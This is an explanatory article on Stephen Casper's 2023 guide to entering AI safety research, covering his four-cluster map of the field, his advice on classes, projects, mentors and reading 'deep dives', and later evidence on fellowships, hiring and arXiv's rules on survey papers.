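# Stephen Casper's "Advice for Entering AI Safety Research" (2023)

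## What is the post, and how does it divide up AI safety research?

*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes AI safety research as work "to identify, prevent, and mitigate unintended behavior in AI systems". This behaviour can be as ordinary as a driving program that misreads the road, or as grave as a very capable system that people can no longer control.

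On 2 June 2023 Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student in computer science at MIT, posted "Advice for Entering AI Safety Research", a short guide written mainly for undergraduates that takes about five minutes to read. He thought existing guides were worth reading, but he wanted to add his own view and write down the things he often found himself telling people. In *Vael Gates's Shortform*, a page of brief notes, Gates recorded, for example, Casper recommending in person the same programme of intensive reading that he calls the most important advice in the post.

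Casper came to AI safety early. *Stephen M. Casper*, Abugov's December 2020 profile for Harvard's student newspaper, describes him as a statistics student who was really a computer scientist. His thesis was about a threat to reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error. He also sat on the board of the college's club for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do good. By the time he spoke to Effective Thesis, an organisation that supports students with thesis research, he was in his second year at MIT under Dylan Hadfield-Menell and had worked on technical AI safety for more than four years. He therefore wrote the guide with real research experience, but nearly all of it was in one part of the field, and he had not finished his doctorate.

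Casper published the post on two discussion sites, LessWrong and the EA Forum. LessWrong hosts essays on reasoning and, increasingly, on AI, while the EA Forum belongs to the effective altruism movement. A third site, the Alignment Forum, is closely tied to LessWrong and carries more specialised writing on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Readers on all three sites vote posts up or down, and the votes add up to a score in points.

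The guide received little attention. On LessWrong, where Casper writes as scasper, it had 27 points and two comments in December 2025. Twelve of the twenty posts on the first page of his profile had scored higher, with a top score of 287. On the EA Forum, the guide had 14 points and one comment, about cheap ways to earn college credit. Richard Ngo's *AGI safety career advice* (2023), posted exactly one month earlier, had 215 points on the EA Forum in April 2025, roughly fifteen times Casper's score there. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) On LessWrong, Ngo's piece had 131 points and 24 comments in May 2024, roughly five times Casper's score.

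The same list included an earlier post by Casper on where to be a professor of AI safety, but not this one, so a student browsing LessWrong for career advice could easily have missed the guide. It does not appear to have been copied to the Alignment Forum or cited in later career guides. Points mostly measure attention from people who already use these sites, and they don't count a student who got the link from a friend. The low score is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the advice, though it does mean that hardly anyone has argued with Casper about it in public.

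### The four clusters

Casper begins with a map of AI safety research. He thinks the field falls fairly well into four clusters, by topic and by skill, and he places them at the corners of a square. He told Effective Thesis that the map might help people work out where their interests and skills fit best.

In the deep learning cluster, people write code every day. They work with neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from a vast set of numbers adjusted during training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. They try to publish at machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and, like most people in machine learning, usually post their papers first on arXiv, an open site where work appears before peer review. Casper placed himself in this cluster, along with most graduate students in computer science. In his own projects, for example, he attacked networks to make them fail and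 used the attacks to interpret them, which means learning something about what goes on inside.

Casper credits the conceptual cluster with most of the field's basic ideas and vocabulary. Its researchers tend to have a background in mathematics or philosophy, and most of their work involves no coding. A typical topic is embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Casper's reading list includes a survey of it. Much of the cluster's research appears on the Alignment Forum and never becomes an academic paper.

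Casper says people in governance try to use policy and politics to make AI development healthier and less dangerous. Most have policy backgrounds, though he adds that the work benefits greatly from technical insight. He says less about this cluster than the others and doesn't mention where its members publish. He explained to Effective Thesis that governance was probably the cluster he was "least qualified to talk about", but added that it might be among the most neglected and most important. Similarly, only one of the sixteen surveys he recommends is labeled "governance", while at least half a dozen cover deep learning topics.

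The applications cluster deals with problems that AI systems cause now. In the interview, Casper's examples are self-driving cars and recommender systems, which choose the next video or product a person sees. He doesn't say what background researchers in this cluster typically have or where they usually publish.

Casper sees many connections between neighbouring corners of the square and few between opposite corners, though he acknowledges that some exist. Deep learning is opposite governance, and conceptual work is opposite applications, so each area connects mainly with the two areas next to it. For example, someone who retrains a recommender system to stop promoting harmful videos is combining deep learning with applications. This is Casper's impression of his field, and he doesn't support it with a count of papers or people.

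Other overviews divide the field differently. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, a data-driven map from 2022, groups the research into five clusters, including governance and value alignment (extracting human preferences and stopping AI systems from acting against them). *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)* is a much finer list of technical tasks, such as looking for flaws in models, monitoring them while they run, and marking their output so that others can trace it. Both sort the field by subject, while Casper's post sorts it at least as much by what people do day to day. His approach is probably more useful to a second-year student, who may not know yet whether she wants to study value alignment but does know whether she likes to code. However, his categories are broad. "Deep learning" covers several subfields with their own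 literatures, and the map alone doesn't help her choose among them.

### Why applications are on the map

Casper says that many people might not emphasise the applications corner in an overview of AI safety. He calls it "neartermist" work, meaning work on harms that are already here. He includes it because the problems are important even where no catastrophe is at stake, and because working on them brings the AI safety community into contact with the outside world, yields technical tools, and helps people build strategies for governance.

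He supports the last two with a thought experiment. Suppose researchers did a great job of solving any one of the problems in this area. He thinks it is very unlikely that they would do so without developing many useful technical and governance strategies along the way.

That seems right, but it only shows that some benefit carries over, not how much, or whether the same year of work aimed directly at catastrophic risk would have achieved more. A reader who cares only about catastrophe could accept every step of the argument and still choose another area of research. Casper can reply with his first point, that self-driving cars and recommender systems matter in their own right, but this disagreement is more about values than about research strategy.

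Casper seems to have cared a lot about contact with the outside world. On the EA Forum, where he comments as stecas, he strongly objected to a post that compared the risk of human extinction with donations to global health charities, because he thought such comparisons would persuade almost nobody and would make enemies. In another comment, he wrote that he worked on AI safety tools because he thought AI doom was unlikely but still likely enough to be his top personal priority, but that he gave his own money to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell.

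### Casper's own path across the square

In 2023 Casper's work was in the deep learning corner. It has since shifted a long way towards governance, the diagonally opposite corner, though he had seen relatively few connections between the two.

In a comment that appears to date from 2023, stecas wrote that he very badly wanted to delay the arrival of advanced AI, to give people more time to prepare. His work at the time was mostly about making alignment easier. He wrote that he might leave that for work that makes risky AI harder to build, or that helps people respond to threats and endure them.

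The next year he was third author, of 33, on a paper about exactly this territory. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, define the field as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". They see three ways for it to help:

- It can identify where a government needs to step in. Someone who tracks advances in AI video generation can predict the risk from deepfakes more accurately.
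- It can inform a choice between policies, such as whether to make developers register their systems or disclose facts about them, where the better option may depend on technical details.
- It can make a rule enforceable. If outside auditors can test a model reliably without seeing its inner workings, a safety requirement has more force.

Casper's jobs also moved toward AI governance. SCAI's *Stephen Casper* (2025), an April 2025 contributor biography on a Singapore government site, describes him as working on technical AI governance while still at MIT. Casper (2025) announced on Bluesky that he had finished a six-month residency at the UK government's AI Security Institute. He then completed his doctorate, and Harvard Kennedy School, a school of public policy, now lists him as an assistant professor. As of October 2026, he and Anka Reuel, the lead author named first on the 2024 paper, run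 a lab at the school's Belfer Center. According to the center's *Technical AI Governance Research* page, the lab aims to close gaps in the understanding and tools that people need to govern AI.

Casper's opinions also seem to have changed. In 2023, his own work was mostly about making alignment easier. When Liron Shapira interviewed him in 2026, Shapira introduced him as a "governance hawk" who wants taxes and regulation to keep the leading AI companies in check, worries relatively little about extinction from a rogue superintelligence, and would prefer less research on alignment.

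This counts only slightly against the map as a description of 2023. Reuel and colleagues present their 2024 paper as an introduction to technical AI governance, which would be odd if many people had already been working on it a year earlier. The paper, which has 33 authors, catalogues open problems and includes a table matching them to readers' backgrounds, from machine-learning theory to cryptography and hardware engineering. But the need for such work was visible before Casper's guide appeared. The Careers list on LessWrong includes "AI Governance Needs Technical Work", a post from September 2022, nine months before the guide.

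The trouble comes when a student treats the square as a guide to where to go. Few connections between two corners might mean that there is little worth doing between them. It might equally mean that the work is important and hardly anyone has the skills for it. The drawing looks the same in either case. Casper never tells anyone to avoid the diagonals, and his remark that governance benefits from technical insight points the other way, but it is one sentence, and a student who likes to code could easily read past it. His own career is only one case. Still, it favours the second reading, at least for this diagonal. (Nothing in it bears on the other one, between conceptual work and applications.)

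Casper took his old skills with him when he made the move. He mentors newcomers through MATS, a research training programme, where he leads the *TAIGR* stream. The stream's first project area is tamper resistance for open-weight models. Developers publish the trained numbers (weights) of these models, so anyone can alter them, and the research aims to make their safeguards hard to remove. This is deep learning research, done by people who code. Reuel and colleagues list modification-resistant models among the open problems of technical AI governance, because such models would give regulators more options.

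The border between the two fields is therefore blurry. Reuel and colleagues separate technical AI governance from AI safety because it does not aim directly at making AI systems safer, though they accept that the two overlap. Casper's 2023 post counts every kind of governance as AI safety. Watermarking, which hides a detectable signal in AI-generated text or images, is one of Reuel and colleagues' first examples of a governance problem, but it also has its own entry in the 2025 taxonomy of technical safety research. A student who wants to work on it could reasonably apply to either kind of group.

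## What does the post say about classes, projects, mentors and contacts?

Wherever on the square a student hopes to end up, Casper thinks her knowledge and skills rest on the same four pillars: classes, projects, reading and a network. (He counted five when he spoke to Effective Thesis, listing mentorship separately, but the guide includes it under projects.) He puts much more weight on projects, which he calls "everything", than on classes, which he calls "essential but easily overrated".

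### Classes

Casper expects most of what students learn in class to be useless to them later, whether or not they go into research. He thinks good classes still teach basic ideas and, more importantly, how to think. Most of his rules are about getting that benefit without spending too much time on it. He advises students to pick whichever major requires the fewest unwanted courses, and to get a minor only if their courses happen to meet its requirements. He also recommends learning the standard prerequisites on Khan Academy, a free site of online lessons, or somewhere similar, which leaves room for classes on things that are harder to learn alone. Many classes end in a project, and he suggests using it to try out a research idea.

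Some universities require credit for those prerequisites even if a student already knows the material. The EA Forum commenter who wrote about cheap college credit used an online provider called Sophia and completed four courses in one summer month. They estimated that a student could meet half of her general requirements for $100 or $200, though she would learn far less than in an ordinary college class. By Casper's reasoning, that trade is fair at least for courses the student never wanted to take.

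He also warns against taking hard classes out of pride and against striving for straight A's. He uses the verb "goodhart" for this mistake, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Grades are a rough measure of learning, but a student who goodharts them chases the grade itself, and Casper thinks her research skills will suffer. He used to hear the same advice but thought he was an exception who could take hard classes, get great grades and do great research if he worked hard enough. "I didn't succeed," he writes, but he doesn't say which of the three he failed to do.

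His evidence on majors is also personal. He says his statistics degree never limited his opportunities in computer science, but the degree was from Harvard, and statistics is about as close to machine learning as a student can get without majoring in computer science. For a history student at a university few admissions committees know, the transcript may be the first thing anyone looks at. A student whose scholarship depends on her grade average can't be relaxed about B's either. His experience doesn't show how common such cases are.

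### Projects and mentors

Casper says there is nothing like a project for developing research skills, and that mentorship is key for anyone new to a field. The best and rarest kind of mentor brings the student onto a project that the mentor is also working on, close to the mentor's own agenda. Failing that, someone may offer guidance and fairly regular meetings without working alongside the student or having much at stake in the result. The difference is probably mostly that a mentor who needs the result has a reason to check the student's work promptly.

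A beginner will therefore often work on somebody else's idea, which Casper thinks is probably good at first. He chose his own thesis topic partly as a follow-up to earlier safety research, and he told Effective Thesis that building on existing work gave him people to contact. A beginner's project doesn't have to involve AI safety, since she will gain useful experience either way.

Ngo puts more weight on the mentor. He calls alignment "mentorship-constrained" and tells people with little research experience to make finding the best possible mentor their main priority. Most of the best researchers weren't working on alignment when he wrote, so he thought the best mentor might well be outside it. He and Casper also differ on conceptual work, which is one corner of Casper's square. Ngo tells junior researchers to assume that such research is useless until it is turned into code or theorems,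 and to do that themselves. Casper gives no such warning. Ngo's main exception is threat modelling, which means working out how AI might lead to catastrophe. He wants beginners to have fast feedback so that they can see how quickly they are making progress, and an essay on the nature of agency rarely provides that.

Gabriel Mukobi, who posted career advice for empirical safety researchers in 2024, is closer to Casper on classes. He suggests taking one or two on machine learning fundamentals, then doing many manageable projects with a good mentor or talented collaborators. So all three advisers want students to start research early. They also write for the same few websites, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent advisers.

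Casper remembers making the mistake, during his thesis, of persisting for a long time with experiments that weren't working. Published papers had given him the wrong idea of how often experiments succeed, because researchers don't write papers about the ones that fail. At first he set up each experiment the way he wanted it, pressed "run" and expected it to work, but it almost never did. He recommends building the simplest possible version first, then adding complications step by step until the experiment is big enough for a paper. In his topic, where one agent learns behaviour that makes another fail, a student might begin with a game of three or four moves before trying a full video game. If the small version fails, there are only a few places to look for the fault.

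Casper says students should start planning for summer in November by looking for openings and talking to professors. That timing is about right for some programmes. Anthropic closed applications on 12 January 2026 for research fellowships starting in May and July. But Pivotal's nine-week London fellowship took applications until 3 May for a 29 June start, so students who begin looking after November still have options.

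All this should lead to a paper. "It is papers, not grades that will get you far," Casper writes, and he thinks students will want their names on some before they apply to graduate school. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, sets the bar for a top-20 doctoral programme in machine learning at roughly one workshop paper as first author and one major conference paper as third author.

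### Contacts

Casper recommends cold-emailing people to ask for a conversation, but warns that well-known people seldom reply. He told Effective Thesis that graduate students are easier to reach than professors with "a million things to do", and invited readers to write to him.

Casper suggests asking researchers what they are working on and what they think someone should do next. Many have more ideas than time, and the person who suggests a project is also a natural collaborator on it. If a student has her own idea, he suggests writing it up in a shared Google document and finding people to comment. He did this with his thesis. Effective Thesis introduced him to a few researchers, and after talking to them he asked whether he could follow up later or send a proposal for comments. Supervisors are supposed to give this kind of feedback, but he also found it useful to hear from people with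 other expertise.

An email can sometimes lead to a job. Ngo has a friend who has held a job at each of four leading alignment organisations, and none of those jobs existed until she suggested that the organisation hire someone with her skills. She is surely unusual, and the field was smaller then than it is now.

### What fellowships and employers select for

Many newcomers now try to enter through a fellowship, a few months of research under a mentor, but places are scarce. According to MATS's *Summer 2026* page, that summer's cohort was the programme's largest yet, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. About 2,200 people applied, and roughly one in eighteen got an offer. The applicant count comes from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's data published outside MATS's website. Pivotal accepts about 3% of its applicants and gives a range of 1–5% for similar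 programmes. It also says that a strong match with a particular mentor can often matter more than overall background, so it is worth reading the mentors' papers before applying.

These numbers result from the shortage that Ngo described in 2023. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and heard that too few senior people are available to supervise juniors. Technical organisations therefore look for people who need little supervision. The evidence they trust most, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications, is that a candidate has worked directly with someone whose judgement they know.

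This qualifies what Casper says about papers. A paper helps, but the mentor who watched the student write it may help more. The top tier of mentorship is therefore more valuable than he suggests, since it can produce both the paper and the reference. The MATS application data partly support this. References from AI safety organisations carried more weight in selection than any other kind. Among people who got in, though, such a reference was only modestly related to how mentors later rated them, and most of that link disappeared once the analyst took the rest of the application into account. So a good contact may help someone get in without showing much about how well she will do there.

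The same data include scores on CodeSignal, a standardised coding test, which are a little like Casper's straight A's. The scores predicted admission fairly well. In a random pair of one successful and one unsuccessful applicant, the successful one had the higher score 70–78% of the time. But the correlation between the scores and mentors' later ratings was about zero. Mentors only rate people who got in, so the weakest scorers are mostly missing from the comparison, and that alone would shrink the correlation. Still, three cohorts showed the same pattern, and the analyst recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight.

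Other parts of the application did not predict mentors' ratings much better. In *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, a more detailed part of the analysis, all the measured features together accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts. Each calculation covered only 55 to 67 fellows. A rejection is therefore weak evidence about how good a researcher someone would be.

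Employers' statements mostly support Casper's emphasis on projects. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 people at leading AI safety organisations strongly urged applicants to publish their work, including blog posts and small tools as well as research. The hiring managers in BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* wanted people who can lead work independently, with a track record from either years of employment or a few impressive projects. OpenAI (2026) said its new safety fellowship would prioritise research ability, technical judgement and execution over specific credentials, though it also required references.

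Applicants to the Anthropic Fellows Program don't need published research, a doctorate or machine-learning experience, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a university careers notice for the cohort starting in January 2027. The notice lists strong Python programming as the main technical requirement. Anthropic reports that over 80% of earlier fellows produced a paper during the programme and over 40% received a full-time offer. The programme could still give most of its places to people who already have papers.

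Research isn't the only skill in demand, either. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* counts the skills attached to AI safety and security jobs on one large job board between March 2023 and March 2026. Research was the most common, at 43% of all postings. At the big AI companies, information security was more common than research, at 49% to 37%. Casper was writing for would-be researchers and gives no advice on getting into information security.

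### What to practise when agents write the code

Casper told Effective Thesis that the four parts of a thesis are knowing what questions to work on, learning the background, doing the work (in his case, experiments) and writing it up. A beginner with no ideas of her own could once help with the work by coding a mentor's experiments, but AI agents can now do much of that. A friend of Mukobi's joined MATS in 2023 without having studied computer science, let GPT-4 write most of the code for their experiments, and did very well.

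The people MATS interviewed expect demand for junior technical execution to fall within two to five years. They also said that senior engineers get far more out of AI agents because they notice badly designed code, while juniors often accept it and someone has to rewrite it later. Checking an agent's code is therefore worth practising, though it is less clear how anyone learns to do it without first writing a fair amount of bad code.

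*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models and people design experiments, separately from how well they code. It set eight open-ended AI research tasks, on topics such as choosing training data and making models resist attack, and the same AI agent did all the coding. Either a model or one of 24 human experts decided what to try next and what to conclude, with up to 40 hours of computing time on a single chip. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a given score and the model needed 20, the model counted as twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

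Progress on these tasks was easier to measure than in most research, since each came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though four tasks are too few to be confident about the size of the drop. People were also better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied from run to run, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed (the number that sets the random parts of a run). It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, while the experts typically changed one thing at a time, which is close to Casper's rule about starting simple. A student can practise both measuring variation and changing one thing at a time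 on very small models.

Everyone in the study received a ready-made problem. Casper thought that choosing the problem was perhaps the most important part of a thesis and the easiest to overlook, and models still seem to be worse at this than experienced researchers. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% for another researcher. The margin of error on the model's score is about ten points either way, and newer models have come out since.

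The human figure also needs care because it covers only pairs with a wide gap between the scores, from researchers who felt strongly after discussing the proposals. Before discussion, agreement was just 53%. Some disputes were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because somebody had misread the proposal. The misreadings are a decent argument for Casper's shared document, because if experienced researchers misread each other's proposals, a student should find out early whether anyone understands hers.

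In *IdeaTaste* (2026), researchers had AI agents write more than 90,000 proposals and compared them with papers that people later published in 2026. The agents were better at finding the general directions people pursued than at arriving at the same concrete approaches. An approach that nobody took may still be good, so this is stronger evidence that models choose differently from people than that they choose badly.

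Any list of things people still do better than AI may soon be out of date. On Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, the efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. But Jaffe and Sherburn barred their experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. A student in 2026 has no such restriction, so she can ask a model to propose twenty experiments, then run the two she thinks most informative and repeat them before she believes the answer.

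## What is a "deep dive", and is reading the right place to start?

In *Advice for Entering AI Safety Research*, Casper tells students to do "deep dives", which means reading a great deal about one narrow topic. This can help a student who asks a model for twenty experiments decide which two are worth running. Casper says this is "probably by far the most important piece of advice" in the guide, but he doesn't explain the term there. He explains it in an earlier LessWrong post, *Deep Dives*, which isn't in his list of posts from 16 February 2023 onwards and so is at least a few months older than the guide.

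### The five steps

Casper wrote the earlier post for people who need experience to get research opportunities but need those opportunities to get experience. They can do a deep dive alone. It has five steps, and he gives a reason for each.

1. Get an overview of current research in a field from surveys, posts and reading lists. Textbooks usually help little, because they cover settled ideas. The overview gives the student a mental map and helps her choose a topic.
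2. Pick a narrow subfield. She might take whatever one survey paper cites, or the area in which a particular professor works. Casper prefers depth to breadth because it brings her close to the understanding of people who do the research, and he knows no better source of ideas.
3. Read 50 or more papers from that subfield, at about one a day. He picked the number because many papers cite about that many others.
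4. Take notes on every paper and keep them in one searchable place. They help her remember what she read, and she will need them for the last step.
5. Finish with a capstone project, such as a blog post, a research proposal, a survey paper or a code repository that other people can use. It makes her apply what she has learned, gives her a feel for work in the area, and leaves her with something to show people.

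The reason for reading 50 papers is looser than the others. "Advice for Entering AI Safety Research" suggests that a student who has read that many could write the background section of a new one. But authors often cite work they have only skimmed, so some may not have read and taken notes on 50 papers themselves. A very new subfield may also have fewer than 50 papers worth reading.

Gates wrote down a spoken version of Casper's advice, in which the number was 40 to 50 papers and the result was knowledge comparable to that of people working in the area. Casper also said he would trade any class he had ever taken for a deep dive, and that one was worth doing even if it took four months. That pace is about three papers a week, which a student could manage alongside a full set of courses.

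"Comparable knowledge" probably overstates what a student gets from reading 50 papers. Failed experiments rarely become papers, so she reads mostly about successes. People in the area also know which obvious ideas don't work, and she learns little of that by reading. She can pick up some of it in the capstone if she runs an experiment.

### A worked example

Casper told Effective Thesis that it would have been very useful for him to spend a few weeks or months reading perhaps 50 papers on his thesis topic, adversarial reinforcement learning. In this field, researchers train systems in conditions designed to make them fail. The topic is still too broad for a deep dive, since an attacker might corrupt what an agent sees, tamper with its rewards or play against it. A student could narrow it to Casper's own question of how one agent can learn to make another fail.

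She finds a survey with 150 references and starts with the 20 that deal with hostile opponents. To find papers newer than the survey, she looks up the five most relevant papers on Google Scholar and follows the "cited by" link under each. She picks 30 more from those lists, favoring papers that appear on several. (A commenter on Casper's post also recommends Connected Papers, which maps related work.) At one paper per weekday, all 50 take her ten weeks. If each takes an hour and a half, including the note, that is 75 hours.

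Casper wants each note to give a quick summary of the paper's methods and contributions. For this topic, she might record which game the researchers used, what the attacker could observe, how long it trained, how often the victim lost before and after, and whether anyone tried a defence. She could also note what the paper left untested. Because she asks the same questions every time, she can compare the answers at the end. Suppose 41 of the papers attack a victim that has stopped learning and only four let it keep learning. She may have found a neglected question, or a kind of experiment so unstable that people give up on it. She can't tell which from her notes, so this is a good moment to email one of the researchers.

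She could then write a proposal for studying victims that keep learning, or build a repository that reproduces two of the published attacks in the same small game. The repository would teach her more about doing experiments, and a very simple game should run on a laptop. Casper says nobody needs a mentor for a deep dive, but he suggests asking someone in the field what the capstone should be, or showing them the result.

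### Survey papers

The most ambitious capstone is a survey paper, which reviews and organises the research on a topic. In a version Casper described to Effective Thesis, a student does several deep dives on closely connected topics, then writes a long research proposal or a high-quality survey that pays particular attention to gaps in the field.

He hadn't done anything so ambitious before he started his doctorate, but he had recently written a survey on interpretability with several co-authors, and he said nothing else he had done compared with it. He had learned a lot about the subject, become more critical of it in ways that were shaping his later work, and come away with many ideas for projects that nobody was doing. He thought every particularly good research idea he'd had followed from very deep reading.

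That last remark is weaker evidence than it sounds. Casper tries to read at least one paper a day that he wouldn't otherwise have read, so all his ideas, good and bad, come after a lot of reading. His account of the survey is more convincing because he can compare it with his other projects. But he wrote the survey as a doctoral student with collaborators, and an undergraduate working alone may get less out of writing one and take much longer.

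He also tells students to start their reading with surveys. The guide lists 16, by subject. Some subjects are technical, such as anomaly detection (noticing when an input is unlike anything a system saw in training) and backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave). Others are more speculative, such as less dangerous ways to build AGI. The last four surveys are labelled "General problems", "Other general problems", "Some more general problems" and "Yet another survey of general problems". One of those four would suit the first step of a deep dive, and a survey on a single subject would suit the second. A list from 2023 is now old for this field, but students can also use "cited by" on the surveys to find newer ones.

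Casper also warns that a student is probably being "much too parochial" if everything she reads about AI safety is posted or discussed on the Alignment Forum. He says only that there is a lot more to read, but his list helps show why. It includes backdoors, anomaly detection and recommender systems, which many computer scientists study without considering themselves part of the AI safety community. A student who relied on the forum would see their work only when someone there mentioned it.

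Following citations works well for technical subjects but less well for conceptual research, much of which never becomes an academic paper. A student of embedded agency who used only Google Scholar could miss much of the debate. She would also need to follow links between forum posts and count some of those posts towards her 50.

### Read first or build first?

Casper says that projects "are everything", which seems to conflict with making deep dives his most important advice. In *Deep Dives*, he mostly resolves this by calling them the best academic experiences he has had "aside from research projects themselves", which puts projects first. But a student usually needs someone to take her on before she can join a good project, while she can start a deep dive right away. The deep dive ends in a small project of her own, which may persuade someone to offer her a bigger one.

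People have still questioned the order of the steps. One commenter on *Deep Dives* would choose the capstone first, while staying very willing to change it, because he finds it hard to learn without a purpose. When in doubt, he picks something that confuses him, works it out, and then writes the explanation that would have helped him at the start. This keeps all of Casper's steps but moves the last one to the front. A student who chooses before she knows the field may well pick something that has already been done, but she will find that out as she reads, and having a project will have given her a reason to read carefully.

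Others doubt that most students can manage without a class. Someone replying on Gates's page points out that classes provide guidance, present material in a sensible order, and use homework to make people engage with it, which is hard to find the time and energy to do alone. The same person accepts that classes are inefficient for people who are very self-driven, know what they want to learn, and can come up with new ideas without much guidance, and suggests that everyone try to find out whether they are like this. A deep dive is a fairly quick way to find out. Someone who has stopped taking notes by paper eight has lost less than two weeks, and should probably take the class.

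Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, disagrees more seriously. In 2025 he advised newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a neural network, to learn the minimum and then do research. He allows at most a month for the basics and favors breadth over depth during it. Beginners then do mini-projects of one to five days each, followed by research sprints of one or two weeks, and continue the best sprint. He warns against only reading. In the ten weeks that the student above spends on her 50 papers, a beginner following Nanda's advice could learn the basics, finish three or four mini-projects and complete two sprints.

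Much of this disagreement stems from how long an experiment takes. Nanda thinks his field is unusually easy to learn alone because it doesn't need much computing power and results come quickly. A student in that field who unknowingly repeats a known result loses a few days and learns how to produce it. A student whose project involves a semester of interviews with regulators would lose the whole semester to the same mistake, so she should read first. Coding agents have made many experiments quicker to set up, which strengthens Nanda's case in the deep learning corner of Casper's square but does little for it in governance.

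The two plans are also easy to combine. Casper told Effective Thesis that this kind of reading is sometimes better alongside a project, and suggested using a course project as an excuse for a deep dive. In a fifteen-week semester, a student could spend a week on surveys, read ten papers in the next two, and run a tiny experiment in week four. She would then read the other 40 papers by the end of week twelve, with her own problem in mind.

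### When AI can write the survey

Casper suggested that a student who had worked really hard on a survey might post it on arXiv, or otherwise on LessWrong or somewhere similar. Posting a survey on arXiv is now much harder. On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* that its computer science category would consider survey and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. According to 404 Media, arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month and said that language models had made them easy to churn out. arXiv presented the change as stricter enforcement of existing rules.

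arXiv then added other restrictions. Gault (2026) reports that since January new authors have needed an endorsement from an established author, where an academic email address used to be enough, and that in May arXiv said it would impose one-year bans on people who submit AI slop. Since 1 October, arXiv has limited everyone to two papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls this limit a stopgap while arXiv decides how to handle more capable AI tools. The site received 40,363 submissions that September, about twice as many as two years earlier.

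A student who has spent ten weeks on one survey won't reach the monthly limit, but the other rules may be a problem, because she needs to know somebody who can endorse her and peer review can take months. In the meantime she can post the survey on LessWrong, as Casper suggested, or in a university archive if she has access to one. The Stanford Digital Repository, for example, accepts surveys from Stanford authors and gives each a permanent identifier.

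Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written*, tested arXiv's reasoning. They sorted computer science papers into reviews and other research, then ran AI-text detectors on the titles and abstracts. One detector flagged 7.4% of reviews from 2023 and 43.3% of those from 2025. For other papers, the share rose from 2.7% to 23.3%. Reviews were more likely to be AI-written, but there are far fewer of them. Elazar and Antoniak estimate that in 2025 arXiv posted about 4,800 AI-written reviews and 26,800 other AI-written papers, so a rule about reviews misses most AI-written papers. When they ran the detector on whole papers, the percentages fell by about half, which suggests that many authors had used a model mainly for the abstract.

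The rule also affects some subjects much more than others. Reviews make up 49% of papers in arXiv's Computers and Society section and 2% in computer vision. Among the topics Elazar and Antoniak examined, "safety research" had the highest share of reviews, at about 60%, though that label may well include safety research unrelated to AI.

A detector can't measure a survey's quality. But a survey used to be decent evidence that its author had spent months reading, and it is now much weaker evidence. That makes it less useful to show a professor, though a student who did the reading has learned just as much as before. 404 Media quotes arXiv as complaining that many of the surveys it received were "little more than annotated bibliographies" and didn't properly discuss open problems. Fifty notes in a row would have the same problem. Casper wanted the survey to concentrate on what the field is missing,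 which is harder to do and easier to question the author about afterwards.

AI can still help with the reading. Nanda thinks anyone entering a field without using language models is making a mistake, but in *Lessons from Neel Nanda*, a collection of his remarks, he says that for a deep dive "you need to actually read the paper", with a chat window open for questions about anything confusing. A student will be most tempted to have the model write the notes, since it can summarise 50 papers in minutes. But notes are partly for remembering the papers, and people remember more when they have to recall something for themselves. She could write each note with the paper closed, then ask the model what she left out.

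## Is going to graduate school a low-stakes choice?

Casper ends the guide with graduate school, which he tells students is usually not a high-stakes choice. A student who starts a PhD can drop out after a year or two, or "master out" (leave with a master's degree). Someone who doesn't start one can apply a year or two later, and the option remains for years for people who keep doing research-related work.

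He concludes that graduate school is "just another place to do research", so a student should ask what work she could do there and with whom, then compare that with what a company or nonprofit offers. He does note that a PhD makes it possible to become a professor later and brings more academic freedom, but also means a few more classes and not much money.

The claim about leaving early holds for many students in the United States, where people often start a PhD straight after a bachelor's degree. In much of Europe, students usually need a master's before starting a PhD, so someone who quits leaves with no new degree. Quitting is also riskier for a student whose visa depends on her enrolment, since she may have to leave the country.

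### Choosing a lab

Casper told Effective Thesis that he would put very little weight on the programme itself and much more on the particular professors in it. He would weigh the other students in the lab about as heavily as the professors. Advisers are usually busy, so a student mostly talks to the people who sit next to her. He thinks applicants underestimate how much this matters.

For interviews, Casper recommends an independent literature review, much like the deep dive he recommends to undergraduates. The review is evidence that the applicant can finish something, and it gives her informed opinions about what to work on next. It should also help her find out whether she likes the topic enough to spend several years on it.

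Becoming a professor clearly appealed to Casper. In December 2022, six months before the guide, he posted some thoughts on where to be an AI safety professor. Few professors put much emphasis on catastrophic risks from AI, and he thought one who did could influence many students through teaching, advising and advocacy. He considered MIT, Berkeley and Stanford excellent choices for extremely accomplished people. For others, he suggested rich universities with strong mathematics and a weak computer science department that wanted to grow, where a newcomer might benefit from a period of increased hiring.

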